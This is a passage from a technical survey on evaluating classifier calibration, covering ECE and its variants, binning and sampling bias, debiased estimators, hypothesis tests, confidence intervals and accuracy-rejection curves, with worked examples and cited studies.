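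ECE averages the absolute gaps, but the gaps can also be squared before averaging, which gives large ones more weight. A classifier that is off by 0.10 everywhere has an ECE of 0.10 and a mean squared gap of 0.010. One that is off by 0.30 on a quarter of its cases and perfect on the rest has a lower ECE, 0.075, but a higher mean squared gap, 0.0225. Chidambaram and Ge prove that the square is the only power of the gap that comes from splitting a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score or NLL, into calibration and a remainder. The rule that produces it is the Brier score, so the mean squared gap is the natural calibration measure to report with a Brier score. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.26 for both B and C.

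ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, as *Calibrated Variant Effect Prediction at the Residue Level Using Conditional Score Distributions* notes. The vision transformer had an ECE of 9.42%. Temperature scaling reduced it by raising the confidences, which suggests that the unmodified network was underconfident, rather than overconfident as deep networks often are.

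The simplest signed measure is mean confidence minus accuracy. For model B it is +0.145, the same as its ECE, because B is overconfident in both bins. When the gaps point in opposite directions they cancel, so a signed total of zero proves little. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of tissue images from several centres, adds a calibration slope to ECE. Its authors fit

P(event) = σ(a + b · logit(p)),

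where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) and σ is its inverse. A slope b below 1 means the stated probabilities are too extreme. Applied to the event "the predicted class is right", the slope is 0.91 for model B and 0.26 for model C, a large difference between two models whose ECEs differ by 0.005. Model A has no slope at all, since its confidence never varies. The study computes calibration separately for each held-out part of the data before averaging, because pooling parts with different disease rates lets overestimates and underestimates cancel.

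### Rankings that change with the definition

Nixon and colleagues tested how much these choices matter. They built 32 metrics by combining five two-way options: equal-width or equal-count bins, top class or all classes, errors computed per class or together, a threshold of 0 or 0.01, and absolute or squared gaps. They then used each metric to rank eight recalibration methods on one wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10.

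Six of the eight methods came first under at least one metric. Temperature scaling came first under ECE and its three closest variants, and under none of the other 28. A single change of option could move a method across most of the table:

| Starting metric | Change | Method affected | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Equal-count bins | Temperature scaling | 1 | 5 |
| ECE computed per class | Squared gaps | Histogram binning, fitted per class | 1 | 8 |
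| ECE over all probabilities | Drop those below 0.01 | Isotonic regression | 8 | 1 |

These are ranks for one network, and some reversals may be between methods that were nearly tied. The same paper also reports error values for ImageNet, where histogram binning cut ECE from 0.067 to 0.015, while a version fitted separately to each class raised it to 0.083. When Nixon and colleagues computed the error per class, the per-class version had the lowest error at 0.156, compared with 0.181 for ordinary histogram binning and 0.224 for the unmodified network. Each binning method therefore did best on the metric that resembled it. The per-class values are probably inflated because 1,000 classes leave few predictions in each bin, but this doesn't obviously explain the reversal.

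Rankings also depend on the number of bins. Nixon and colleagues compared rankings at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.59 for metrics with equal-count bins and 0.37 for those with equal-width bins. Nixon and colleagues recommend equal-count bins, per-class errors and squared gaps, but the evidence for squared gaps is mixed, because absolute gaps gave steadier rankings on this test (0.54 against 0.43).

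Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, found the same instability among ensembles. When they used TACE to rank several ensembling techniques on CIFAR-100, each at its best temperature, the order changed with the threshold and the number of bins. They accept TACE for examining one model but not for comparing models, partly because its bias can differ between models. Their test data were unshifted, but nothing about shift would make the rankings more stable. A claim that an ensemble is better calibrated than its alternative is worth little unless it holds under different bins and norms.

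### Why ECE is not a proper score

With unlimited data, the calibration error is zero both for a forecaster who states the true probabilities and for one who always states the overall frequency of the event. The true calibration error therefore can't distinguish the best possible forecast from an uninformative one.

On a finite test set, a forecaster who states the true probabilities can have a higher expected ECE than one who doesn't. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.3 in 50 cases and 0.7 in another 50. A forecaster who states these values has an expected ECE of about 0.052, because the observed frequency in each bin varies by chance. One who says 0.5 every time has an expected ECE of about 0.037, because all 100 cases fall in one bin and chance errors average out better over 100 cases than over 50. ECE is therefore not a proper score, since under a proper score no other forecast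 does better in expectation than the true probabilities.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that on any sample, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases ECE, because a sum of absolute gaps is at least as large as the absolute value of their sum. The paper proves the same for the other calibration measures then known, including smooth ones designed to avoid ECE's jumps.

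They also propose a measure that removes this reward for misreporting. For each cut between 0 and 1, it adds up forecast minus outcome on each side, squares the two sums, adds them, and divides by the squared number of cases. The score is the average over all cuts. For independent outcomes, the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances, so the expected penalty for the true probabilities is the same wherever the cut falls, and a forecaster gains nothing by merging her forecasts into one group. Model A still scores 0 and model B about 0.020, because the new measure also assesses calibration and gives B no credit for separating easy cases from hard ones.

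Ashukha and colleagues describe another trivial solution, writing that constant uniform predictions minimise "ECE-like scores", so an infinite temperature would be optimal. This is true of a classwise score with fixed bins when all classes are equally common, but not of ordinary ECE at any finite temperature, because raising the temperature lowers confidence towards 1/K without changing the predicted class. At a very high temperature, models A, B and C would all have a confidence of about 0.5, an accuracy of 0.70 and an ECE of about 0.20.

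### The mean-replacement test

Ordinary ECE has a trivial solution, which is to give every case a confidence equal to the classifier's accuracy. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) includes a proof that the true calibration error is then zero, because every case has the same confidence and the classifier gets exactly that share of cases right.

Chidambaram and Ge used this construction to cut the vision transformer's ECE to 0.18%. Switching to another calibration measure would not have exposed it, because ACE and a version of ECE that uses smoothing instead of bins also fell to 0.18%. By contrast, temperature scaling reduced ECE by 73% but ACE by only 42%.

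The two proper scores did expose it, but their values after the replacement depend only on the accuracy and the number of classes, not on anything else the network had learned about individual images. A correct prediction contributes −log 0.8514 = 0.16 to the NLL and a wrong one contributes −log(0.1486/999) = 8.81, which gives a weighted average of 1.447. Averaging the Brier score in the same way gives 0.275.

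However, much of the rise in NLL, about 1.03 of the 1.447, comes from dividing the leftover probability equally among the other 999 classes. Chidambaram and Ge point out that a method could replace the confidence but handle the other classes less crudely. NLL would then rise less, and the loss of information would be harder to see.

The problem also appears in research on ensembles. Chidambaram and Ge name two papers on how ensembling affects calibration that report only accuracy, ECE and variants of ECE, so those papers' results could not have exposed a method of this kind.

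A model that assigns a confidence of 0.85 to every prediction has an ECE of zero when its accuracy is 85%. If accuracy falls to 60% on corrupted images, its ECE rises to 0.25. A method that lowers confidence by about the right amount can still get a low ECE on a shifted test set, even if it doesn't distinguish hard images from easy ones. Averaging the members of an ensemble also lowers confidence, so a low ECE under shift doesn't show that the ensemble is less confident on the harder images than on the easier ones.

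### The case for reporting it anyway

A user who reads "90% sure" wants to know whether such predictions are right nine times in ten, which a total NLL or Brier score doesn't show. ECE is also easy to interpret because a value of 0.145 means that confidence is off by 14.5 percentage points on average. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) acknowledges that ECE depends on the number of bins, and that uniformly high confidence can make it deceptively low when accuracy is high. The paper still reports ECE because it is interpretable and a standard baseline.

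Gopalan and Hu show that a user who acts on calibrated probabilities as if they were true does as well as any policy based on those probabilities alone. If the probabilities are miscalibrated and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the user falls short of the best such policy by at most twice the true calibration error for any decision, and by at least the square of that error for some decision.

The guarantee is relative to the information in the forecast. Suppose a clinic earns 1 for accepting a correct prediction, 0 for accepting a wrong one and 0.6 for sending a case to a doctor. With either model A or model B, it accepts every prediction and earns 0.70 per case. A's calibration error of zero means only that the clinic could not do better using A's confidences. B is right on only 44% of the cases it marks 0.70, which the clinic accepts because 0.70 is above 0.6. If the clinic learned this, it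 would send those cases to a doctor and earn 0.78 per case, so B's calibration error measures a loss that the clinic could avoid.

ECE is worth reporting with a proper score, and a high value is more informative than a low one. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating ensembles, reports it alongside NLL and the Brier score. The paper warns that uninformative models can trivially minimise ECE, but still treats a very high value as a sign of inaccurate uncertainty estimates.

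### Calibration-sharpness diagrams

Researchers usually illustrate ECE with a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. The plot doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds or how informative they are, so model A would appear as a single point on the diagonal.

Chidambaram and Ge's calibration-sharpness diagram adds both. They estimate the accuracy at each confidence with a weighted average of nearby cases instead of bins, and draw the density of the confidences along the same axis. Around the curve they draw a band whose width at confidence p is

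(mean score of the cases with confidence p) − (calibration error of the top class at p).

For the Brier score, the first term is the full sum over classes and the second is the squared gap between accuracy and p. A wide band means that predictions made with that confidence score badly for reasons other than top-class miscalibration. Model A would have one point on the diagonal with a band of 0.42. Model B would have two points below the diagonal, with bands of 0.08 on the easy half and 0.56 on the hard half, an average of 0.32. The same plot would show both B's miscalibration and its better separation of cases.

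In the vision transformer experiment, the diagram for mean replacement shows a single confidence with a very wide band. The diagrams also correct a misleading comparison of two less extreme methods. Reliability diagrams make histogram binning look worse calibrated than isotonic regression at confidences near 0.2 and between 0.5 and 0.9. The density shows that it makes almost no predictions near 0.2, so the gap there hardly matters, but its wider bands show a loss that the reliability diagram omits.

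The band includes miscalibration in the classes below the top one and, because it is computed from observed labels, uncertainty that no classifier could remove. A band that widens on corrupted images is therefore as ambiguous as a fall in resolution. Comparing two methods on the same images avoids most of this ambiguity, because the unavoidable uncertainty is the same for both.

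## Binning and sampling bias in calibration error

Computing ECE on a finite test set introduces two errors with opposite signs. If a bin is too wide, overconfidence and underconfidence within it cancel, and ECE is lower than the true calibration error. If a bin holds too few cases, chance creates a gap between confidence and accuracy, and ECE is too high. Both errors depend on the classifier as well as the data, so comparing two methods on the same test set doesn't remove them.

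### Cancellation inside wide bins

Suppose one bin covers confidences from 0.6 to 0.8. Half of its predictions have a confidence of 0.65, and 80% of those are right. The other half have a confidence of 0.75, and 60% of those are right. The bin's mean confidence and its accuracy are both 0.70, so it adds nothing to ECE, even though every confidence in it is off by 0.15. Splitting the bin at 0.7 would reveal the whole error.

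Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error. This follows from Jensen's inequality, since the absolute value of an average gap is never larger than the average of the absolute gaps, and the same holds for squares. They also show that for any fixed set of bins and any two-class classifier whose outputs vary continuously from 0 to 1, some distribution of data gives a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. In that distribution, the stated probability is too low for half of the cases in each bin and too high for the other half. Adding bins never rules this out, so measuring the true calibration error of an ordinary network requires assuming that accuracy varies smoothly with confidence.

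To test whether cancellation matters in practice, Kumar and colleagues recalibrated an image classifier (VGG16, 64.3% accurate on ImageNet) and measured its calibration error on 25,000 images with increasing numbers of bins. With 15 bins the error was about 0.02, and they conclude from finer bins that the true error is at least twice as high. But sampling noise also grows with the number of bins, so some of the increase may be noise. If p(1 − p), the variance of a right-or-wrong outcome, averages 0.15 across bins, noise alone would raise an uncorrected root-mean-square error from 0.020 to about 0.030 between 15 and 100 bins.

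Cancellation also requires both positive and negative gaps within a bin. If a network is overconfident at every level of confidence, as deep networks often are on corrupted images, all the gaps have the same sign, and binning does not reduce ECE computed with absolute gaps. Cancellation is more likely for a classifier close to perfect calibration, because its gaps are small and more likely to change sign within a bin.

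Kumar and colleagues address binning bias by changing the classifier's outputs. Their scaling-binning method fits a smooth recalibration curve on held-out data, divides the curve's outputs into bins with equal numbers of cases, and replaces each output with its bin's average. The classifier then outputs only a finite number of probabilities, so each bin can hold a single value, and errors at different values no longer cancel within a bin. The method loses some resolution because cases that had different confidences now share one.

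### The noise floor of a calibrated classifier

The size of the opposite error follows from a short calculation. The figures in this part and the next are derivations, not published measurements.

Take a bin of n_m cases in which the classifier is perfectly calibrated with accuracy p. The observed accuracy varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/n_m, and for bins that aren't too small its distribution is close to normal. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ is σ√(2/π). The expected gap in the bin is therefore

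√(2p(1 − p) / (π n_m)).

The noise floor is the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier. With 2,000 cases spread equally over 15 bins, each bin holds about 133 cases, and the floor is 0.015 at an accuracy of 95% and 0.032 at 70%. The table gives the floor for other test sets, always with 15 equally full bins of equal accuracy.

| Accuracy | 500 cases | 2,000 cases | 10,000 cases | 50,000 cases |
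|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| 70% | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| 50% | 0.069 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.007 |

Real bins differ in accuracy, which lowers the floor. The square root of p(1 − p) is concave in p, so bins with accuracies spread around 70% have less noise on average than bins all at 70%. Anyone with the saved predictions can avoid this approximation by simulation. They can keep the confidences fixed, randomly mark each prediction as right with a probability equal to its confidence, and compute ECE, then average the ECE over a thousand repetitions.

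### What the floor does to comparisons under shift

The floor can rise as shift lowers accuracy. If a corruption cut a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 70% but left it perfectly calibrated, its ECE on a test set of 2,000 examples would still double, from 0.015 to 0.032. The floor is highest at 50% accuracy and falls again as accuracy drops further. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the same drop from 95% to 70% raises the floor by only 0.007, which is small compared with the calibration errors of overconfident networks on strong corruptions. Many test sets with natural shift are much smaller, so the same drop would raise the floor more on them.

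The floor also matters less as the real gap grows. If the true gap in a bin is d and the standard deviation of the observed accuracy is σ, the expected measured gap is

σ√(2/π) · exp(−d²/2σ²) + d · (1 − 2Φ(−d/σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 2,000 cases, 15 equal bins and an accuracy of 70%, this gives:

| True gap in every bin | Expected ECE | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
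| 0.02 | 0.036 | 0.016 |
| 0.05 | 0.054 | 0.004 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.000 |

Suppose a deep ensemble is perfectly calibrated on a shifted test set of this size, while a single network of the same accuracy is overconfident by 0.10. The expected difference in their measured ECE is only 0.068. If the single network were overconfident by 0.02, the expected difference would be 0.004, and chance could easily reverse the ranking. In both cases, the bias makes the better-calibrated method's advantage look smaller than it is.

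With bins of equal width, the bias also depends on how many bins a classifier fills, so the better-calibrated of two classifiers can have the higher expected ECE. For example, suppose two classifiers are each right on 70% of 500 shifted cases. The first is perfectly calibrated, with confidences spread evenly from 0.4 to 1, which fill nine of the 15 bins. The second has a confidence of 0.72 on every case, so it fills only one. The first has a true calibration error of zero but an expected ECE of about 0.044, while the second has a true error of 0.02 and an expected ECE of about 0.024. This example is extreme, but an overconfident network does put most of its predictions in the top bin, while averaging in an ensemble spreads them out.

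### Measuring the bias when the truth is known

The true calibration error is unknown on real data, so Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated data for which they could compute it. Using the published outputs of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, they fitted a beta distribution to each network's confidences and a simple increasing curve to its accuracy as a function of confidence. They computed the true calibration error from these two curves by integration. They then drew 1,000 artificial test sets from the same curves, applied each estimator to every set, and calculated its bias as the average estimate minus the true error. They measured calibration error as the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, whereas ordinary ECE uses the absolute gap.

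The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models and shrank as the true error grew, as the derivation above predicts for absolute gaps. Even with 5,000 cases, the standard estimate with equal-width bins could be 2 percentage points too high for a perfectly calibrated model. With 200 cases, an average estimate of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the model's confidences were distributed. This matters when comparing an ensemble with a single network, because their confidences are distributed differently even on the same images.

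Roelofs and colleagues used another simulation, with evenly distributed confidences and a 5% false-alarm rate, to test how much data it takes to detect miscalibration. Detecting a true error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points were reliably detectable.

The simulation only approximates the real networks. Average ECE on the artificial data differed from ECE on the original outputs by 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the network. The bias calculations are still valid for the simulated classifiers, but the exact size of the bias for any particular real network is less certain.

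### Bins with equal numbers of cases

The simplest remedy is to give every bin the same number of cases, as Nixon and colleagues' adaptive calibration error does. In the simulation, Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with these equal-mass bins than with equal-width bins for every binned estimator they tried. They attribute the difference to skewed confidences on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which leave too few cases in the lower equal-width bins to estimate accuracy well. The advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where confidences were less skewed.

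For squared gaps the reason is visible in the algebra. A calibrated bin has an expected squared gap of p_m(1 − p_m)/n_m and a weight of n_m/n, so the noise over all bins is

(1/n) Σ_m p_m(1 − p_m).

The number of cases in the bin cancels out, so a bin with 25 uncertain predictions adds far more noise than a bin with 1,800 near-certain ones. Suppose a calibrated classifier is 99% sure of 1,800 cases, and its predictions for the other 200 fall evenly into eight lower bins, with confidences from 0.43 to 0.90. The expected squared error is 0.00080 with equal-width bins and 0.00022 with 15 equal-mass bins.

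The benefit doesn't automatically carry over to ordinary ECE. For the same classifier, the expected ECE is about 0.009 with either kind of bin, because absolute gaps give a sparse bin much less influence on the total. Roelofs and colleagues left absolute gaps for later work. Equal-mass bins still have two advantages for ECE. They split the crowded top bin, where cancellation could otherwise go unnoticed, and they gave steadier rankings in tests by Nixon and colleagues.

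### Subtracting the noise

For squared gaps, the noise has a known formula and can be subtracted. Meteorologists, among them Ferro and Fricker, proposed the correction, and Kumar and colleagues analysed it for classifiers that output a finite number of probabilities:

Σ_m (n_m/n) [ (acc_m − conf_m)² − acc_m(1 − acc_m)/(n_m − 1) ].

The divisor is n_m − 1 because acc_m(1 − acc_m) is on average (n_m − 1)/n_m times p(1 − p). The correction is undefined for a bin with a single case.

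Applied to the worked example, it gives:

| Model | Uncorrected squared error | Debiased squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.0021 |
| B | 0.0343 | 0.0313 |
| C | 0.0346 | 0.0317 |

Model A's estimate is negative because its accuracy on 100 cases matches its confidence more closely than chance would normally allow. Negative values allow the estimates for a calibrated classifier to average zero. Replacing them with zero, which is necessary before taking a square root, brings back some upward bias. For model B, the correction removes most of the squared gap on the easy half, because two errors in 50 cases are weak evidence against a confidence of 0.99. It leaves the hard half almost unchanged.

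Kumar and colleagues prove that the debiased estimator needs fewer cases than the uncorrected one to estimate the squared calibration error to within half its value. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the uncorrected estimator needs a number of cases proportional to the number of bins M, while the debiased one needs a number proportional to √M. The uncorrected estimator's biases are all positive, so with n cases they add up to about M/n. The random errors that remain after the correction can be positive or negative and partly cancel, so their total grows only as √M/n. The proof requires enough cases in every bin, which equal-mass bins ensure.

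In their experiment on CIFAR-10, the debiased estimates were much closer to the value from the full evaluation set with 100 bins, but the results were mixed with ten. They also looked for recalibrated classifiers with a calibration error below 1.5%, allowing for statistical uncertainty. They could accept a classifier with 100 distinct outputs per class when they used the debiased estimator, but only 15 when they used the uncorrected one. The classifier with 15 outputs had a 13% higher mean squared error.

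Ordinary ECE has no such closed formula, because the bias of an absolute value depends on the unknown true gap. Kumar and colleagues suggest a heuristic: treat the observed accuracies as true, simulate new accuracies R_m from a normal distribution with mean acc_m and variance acc_m(1 − acc_m)/n_m, and see how far the extra noise raises ECE. The estimate is

2 · ECE − average of Σ_m (n_m/n) |conf_m − R_m|.

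On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, debiased ECE came much closer to the full-data value than uncorrected ECE did, but the correction can't remove the whole noise floor. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the observed gap already contains sampling noise, and the simulation adds independent noise of the same size. The combined noise has √2 times the standard deviation of the original, so the heuristic subtracts √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the floor. With 2,000 predictions at 70% accuracy, the expected value falls from 0.032 to about 0.019. Debiased ECE values for two methods are therefore easier to compare than raw ones, but a small positive value doesn't establish miscalibration.

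### The monotonic sweep

Roelofs and colleagues proposed a way to choose the number of bins from the data. They assume that true accuracy never falls as confidence rises. The algorithm starts with one equal-mass bin, then tries two, three and so on, and stops as soon as some bin has a lower accuracy than the bin below it. In symbols, the chosen number is

b* = the largest b such that acc_1 ≤ acc_2 ≤ … ≤ acc_b′ for every b′ ≤ b,

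and the estimate is the usual binned error with b* bins. A fall in accuracy is taken as a sign that the bins have become small enough for noise to dominate.

In the simulations based on real networks, the sweep had the lowest bias overall, with a mean absolute bias about 31% below that of the debiased estimator with equal-mass bins. The debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models, where the best number of bins was four or fewer and the sweep used too many. Both beat standard ECE throughout, and Roelofs and colleagues consider the choice between them fairly minor and dependent on how miscalibrated one expects the model to be.

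The estimator can also change which repair an engineer picks. For each of the ten networks, Roelofs and colleagues used standard ECE and the sweep to choose between histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling. Standard ECE led to the correct choice for three networks and the sweep for seven. They judged correctness against an estimate of the true error, computed from fitted curves like those in the simulation. All those curves are increasing, so the reference builds in the sweep's assumption. The evidence is also weak. The two estimators differed on only four networks, and although the sweep did better on all four, four fair coin flips would all land the same way one time in eight. On the two ImageNet networks, both estimators led to the wrong choice.

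For shifted data, the main concern is the assumption that accuracy increases with confidence. Roelofs and colleagues justify it by arguing that a model that maximises likelihood should, given unlimited data, have a ROC curve whose shape implies this pattern. They acknowledge that a difference in distribution between the data splits could break the pattern, but set the possibility aside because researchers normally draw the splits from the same source. Under dataset shift, the training and test distributions differ by definition, so this reason does not apply.

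The sweep can underestimate calibration error when accuracy falls as confidence rises. In a hypothetical shifted test set, half of the cases have a confidence of 0.50 and are right 70% of the time. The other half, perhaps images whose corruption resembles the texture of some class, have a confidence of 0.95 and are right 60% of the time. With two bins, accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.60, so the sweep goes back to one bin. That bin has a mean confidence of 0.725 and an accuracy of 0.65, which gives an error of 0.075, while the true calibration error is 0.275. More data would not help, because the fall in accuracy is not sampling noise.

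If the network had been overconfident in both halves, a single bin would have given the right ECE, because no errors would have cancelled. The sweep is therefore safest on shifted data when the network is either overconfident throughout or underconfident throughout. A mix of the two is more likely when a test set combines several corruptions. A reliability diagram with a fixed number of bins, or a comparison with the debiased estimator, would reveal the failure above.

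### Kernel and smoothed estimators

A kernel estimator replaces bins with a weighted average of nearby cases. Let y_i be 1 if prediction i is right and 0 otherwise, let p_i be its confidence, and let K_h be a bump-shaped function of width h. The estimated accuracy at confidence p is

a(p) = Σ_i K_h(p − p_i) y_i / Σ_i K_h(p − p_i),

and the calibration error is the average of |a(p) − p| over the distribution of confidences. This removes the arbitrary bin edges, but the width h raises the same problem as the width of a bin. A large h blends regions where the gaps have opposite signs, and a small h leaves few cases under the bump.

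Roelofs and colleagues tested a kernel estimator that Zhang, Kailkhura and Han had proposed in 2020. It had the least bias for perfectly calibrated models but by far the most for the curves fitted to real networks. They suggest that its rule for choosing the bandwidth h suited the smooth artificial data in the original paper but failed on the skewed confidences of real networks. Because the estimator does well only when the true error is zero, it is a poor choice for comparing an ensemble with an overconfident network.

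Another approach smooths the errors y_i − p_i and not the accuracy:

∫ | (1/n) Σ_i K_h(t − p_i)(y_i − p_i) | dt,

where the bump K_h has an area of 1. At a very large h this becomes the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence. At a very small h every case stands alone, and the result approaches the average of |y_i − p_i|, which is far above zero even for a calibrated classifier. In between, the smoothed error has the advantage that it changes little when the predictions change little. In Gopalan and Hu's example of two forecasts moved slightly apart from 0.5, the two errors have opposite signs and lie almost on top of each other, so at any moderate h they nearly cancel.

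### Tests for miscalibration

An estimate above zero doesn't show that a classifier is miscalibrated, since the noise floor is above zero too. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *T-Cal*, turn the question into a hypothesis test. For the top class, write U_i = y_i − p_i. The squared gap in a bin is the square of the average U_i, and multiplying it out gives products of pairs of cases. For a calibrated classifier, the product of two different cases averages zero, because their errors are independent and each averages zero. The product of a case with itself is never negative, and these terms produce the bias. T-Cal's statistic leaves them out:

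T = (1/n) Σ_m (1/n_m) Σ_{i≠j in bin m} U_i U_j.

The test statistic T averages zero for any calibrated classifier, including one with a continuous range of outputs, and a version for all the classes works the same way. The test rejects calibration when T is larger than a calibrated classifier would plausibly produce. Lee and colleagues derive a threshold for T but find it conservative, so they recommend setting the threshold by simulating labels from the stated probabilities.

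Lee and colleagues also give an example, with 10,000 cases and several thousand bins, in which the uncorrected squared error was lower on average for a miscalibrated classifier than for a perfectly calibrated one. The miscalibrated classifier was underconfident, so its outcomes were more predictable than its probabilities implied, and the resulting drop in noise outweighed its real error. They note that a different number of bins would avoid this failure.

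The right number of bins depends on how smoothly accuracy varies with confidence. For a moderately smooth curve and two outcomes, it grows in proportion to n^0.4, and the smallest detectable error shrinks in proportion to n^−0.4, so ten times as much data makes that error about 2.5 times smaller. When all the probabilities over ten classes are tested jointly, the same increase in data reduces the smallest detectable error only by a factor of about 1.4. Because the smoothness isn't known in advance, the adaptive version of T-Cal runs the test with 2, 4, 8 and more divisions of the probability range and tightens each threshold to keep the overall rate of false alarms fixed. Lee and colleagues prove that no test can reliably detect miscalibration if the curve is assumed only to be continuous, which agrees with Kumar and colleagues' result about errors hidden within bins.

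### Confidence intervals

A test doesn't measure how large an error is, or show whether one method's error is larger than another's. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) provides an interval for the squared error, using nearly the same statistic as T-Cal, with n_m − 1 in place of n_m. The usual interval, estimate ± z·σ/√n, fails near zero because it can include impossible negative values and because the estimate for a calibrated classifier fluctuates on a smaller scale than 1/√n. Sun and colleagues therefore adjust the lower end, and include zero whenever the estimate is below a separate threshold. With many classes, 15 equal-width bins and a 90% interval, that threshold is 1.28/n, so on 2,000 cases an estimated root-mean-square error below about 0.025 is compatible with perfect calibration.

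The method replaces the bootstrap, which researchers often use for error bars. The bootstrap samples cases from the test set with replacement, so the new set contains copies of the same case. Copies have identical errors, so the product of their errors is positive, which brings back the bias the statistic was designed to remove. In simulations with 100 cases, bootstrap intervals contained the true calibration error much less often than they should have when that error was small.

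A model that predicts Alzheimer's disease had an estimated calibration error of 4.5%. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which excludes zero and so suggests miscalibration. A new method gave an interval from 0 to 8.3%, so the data were compatible with perfect calibration.

The intervals also show how small a difference is worth reporting. Sun and colleagues compared temperature scaling with focal loss, a training loss that gives less weight to easy cases, on the CIFAR-100 test set:

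| Network | Temperature scaling | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-40 | 5.20% (4.26–5.99%) | 7.66% (6.80–8.43%) |
| ResNet-110 | 5.84% (4.92–6.64%) | 6.18% (5.27–6.97%) |

The 90% intervals don't overlap for the DenseNet but overlap almost completely for the ResNet. Overlap alone doesn't prove that two methods are equally calibrated, especially when they are tested on the same images and share some of the noise. But a paper that reported only the ResNet estimates would have ranked the methods on a difference of 0.34 points, even though each estimate is uncertain by more than twice that.

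The guarantee holds for large samples and requires a smooth relation between accuracy and confidence, as well as confidences that cover the whole possible range, with many cases in every bin. A network that is nearly certain of most images leaves its lower bins almost empty, so the interval is less trustworthy for the overconfident networks that researchers compare with ensembles. Shift adds another difficulty, because both the interval and T-Cal assume independent cases. Five corrupted copies of one photograph are not independent, and treating them as if they were would make the intervals too narrow.

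## Accuracy-rejection curves and the areas under them

A clinic that sends doubtful cases to a doctor wants those cases to include the classifier's mistakes. An accuracy-rejection curve measures this more directly than a proper score, which combines it with calibration, while ECE doesn't measure it.

### Building the curve

1. Sort the test cases by confidence, highest first.
2. Reject a share of the cases from the bottom of the list, for example 10%.
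3. Record the accuracy on the cases that remain.
4. Repeat for every share, from rejecting nothing to keeping a single case.

Many papers plot the same information as a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of cases kept, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The worked example gives these points:

| Share rejected | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 70% |
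| 10% | 70% | 73% |
| 25% | 70% | 79% |
| 50% | 70% | 96% |
| 75% | 70% | 96% |

Models B and C have the same curve because both rank the same 50 cases above the other 50. Model A has the worst curve, even though it had the best ECE of the three.

A's confidences are all equal, so the order of its cases is arbitrary. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) averages over all possible orders of the tied cases, which makes A's curve flat. Without such a rule, the result depends on the order in which the cases are stored. Ties also occur in real networks, because computers round a confidence very close to 1 to exactly 1.

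### Thresholds on the probability itself

An accuracy-confidence curve plots a model's accuracy on the cases where its confidence exceeds a threshold τ. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used this curve for deep ensembles. At τ = 0.9999, model C's curve has a point but model B's does not, because model B's confidence never exceeds 0.99.

Ashukha and colleagues object that accuracy-confidence curves depend too much on calibration. Two models with different temperatures keep different numbers of cases at the same confidence threshold τ, so the plot might compare one model's accuracy on its most confident 20% of cases with another's on its most confident 60%. An accuracy-rejection curve compares the models at the same rejection rate. However, a clinic that has fixed a threshold of 0.9 in advance needs the accuracy at that threshold, which the accuracy-confidence curve shows. That curve should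 come with a plot of how many cases exceed each threshold.

### What the curve leaves out

The accuracy-rejection curve depends only on which predictions are right and how the classifier orders them. Any distortion of the confidences that preserves their order leaves the curve unchanged, however much it harms or improves calibration. (Temperature scaling always preserves the order with two classes, but not always with more.)

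Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, use this property to recalibrate confidence estimates for models that answer questions about images. They add one constant to the log-odds of every estimate, chosen so that the average estimate equals the accuracy. Applied to model B, the same correction lowers the estimated chance that a prediction is right from 0.99 to 0.97 and from 0.70 to 0.43. ECE falls from 0.145 to 0.010, and the accuracy-rejection curve doesn't change.

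By contrast, the curve does reveal mean replacement, the trick that gave Chidambaram and Ge's vision transformer a near-zero ECE, because the curve is flat when every image has the same confidence. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses this flat line as a baseline that represents rejecting cases in arbitrary order.

Accuracy-rejection curves can also mislead when classes are imbalanced. Fischer and Wollstadt (2023), in *Precision and Recall Reject Curves*, tested classifiers on 147 adrenal tumours, 45 of them malignant. As they rejected more cases, accuracy rose while precision (the share of predicted positives that are real) and recall (the share of real positives that the classifier finds) fell. Accuracy can rise simply because the classifier is most confident about the common class and most of the rare class has been rejected.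 They recommend plotting precision and recall against the rejection rate when classes are imbalanced. The same caution applies under label shift, which can make a balanced test set imbalanced.

### From a curve to one number

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all coverages:

AURC = ∫ from 0 to 1 of R(c) dc,

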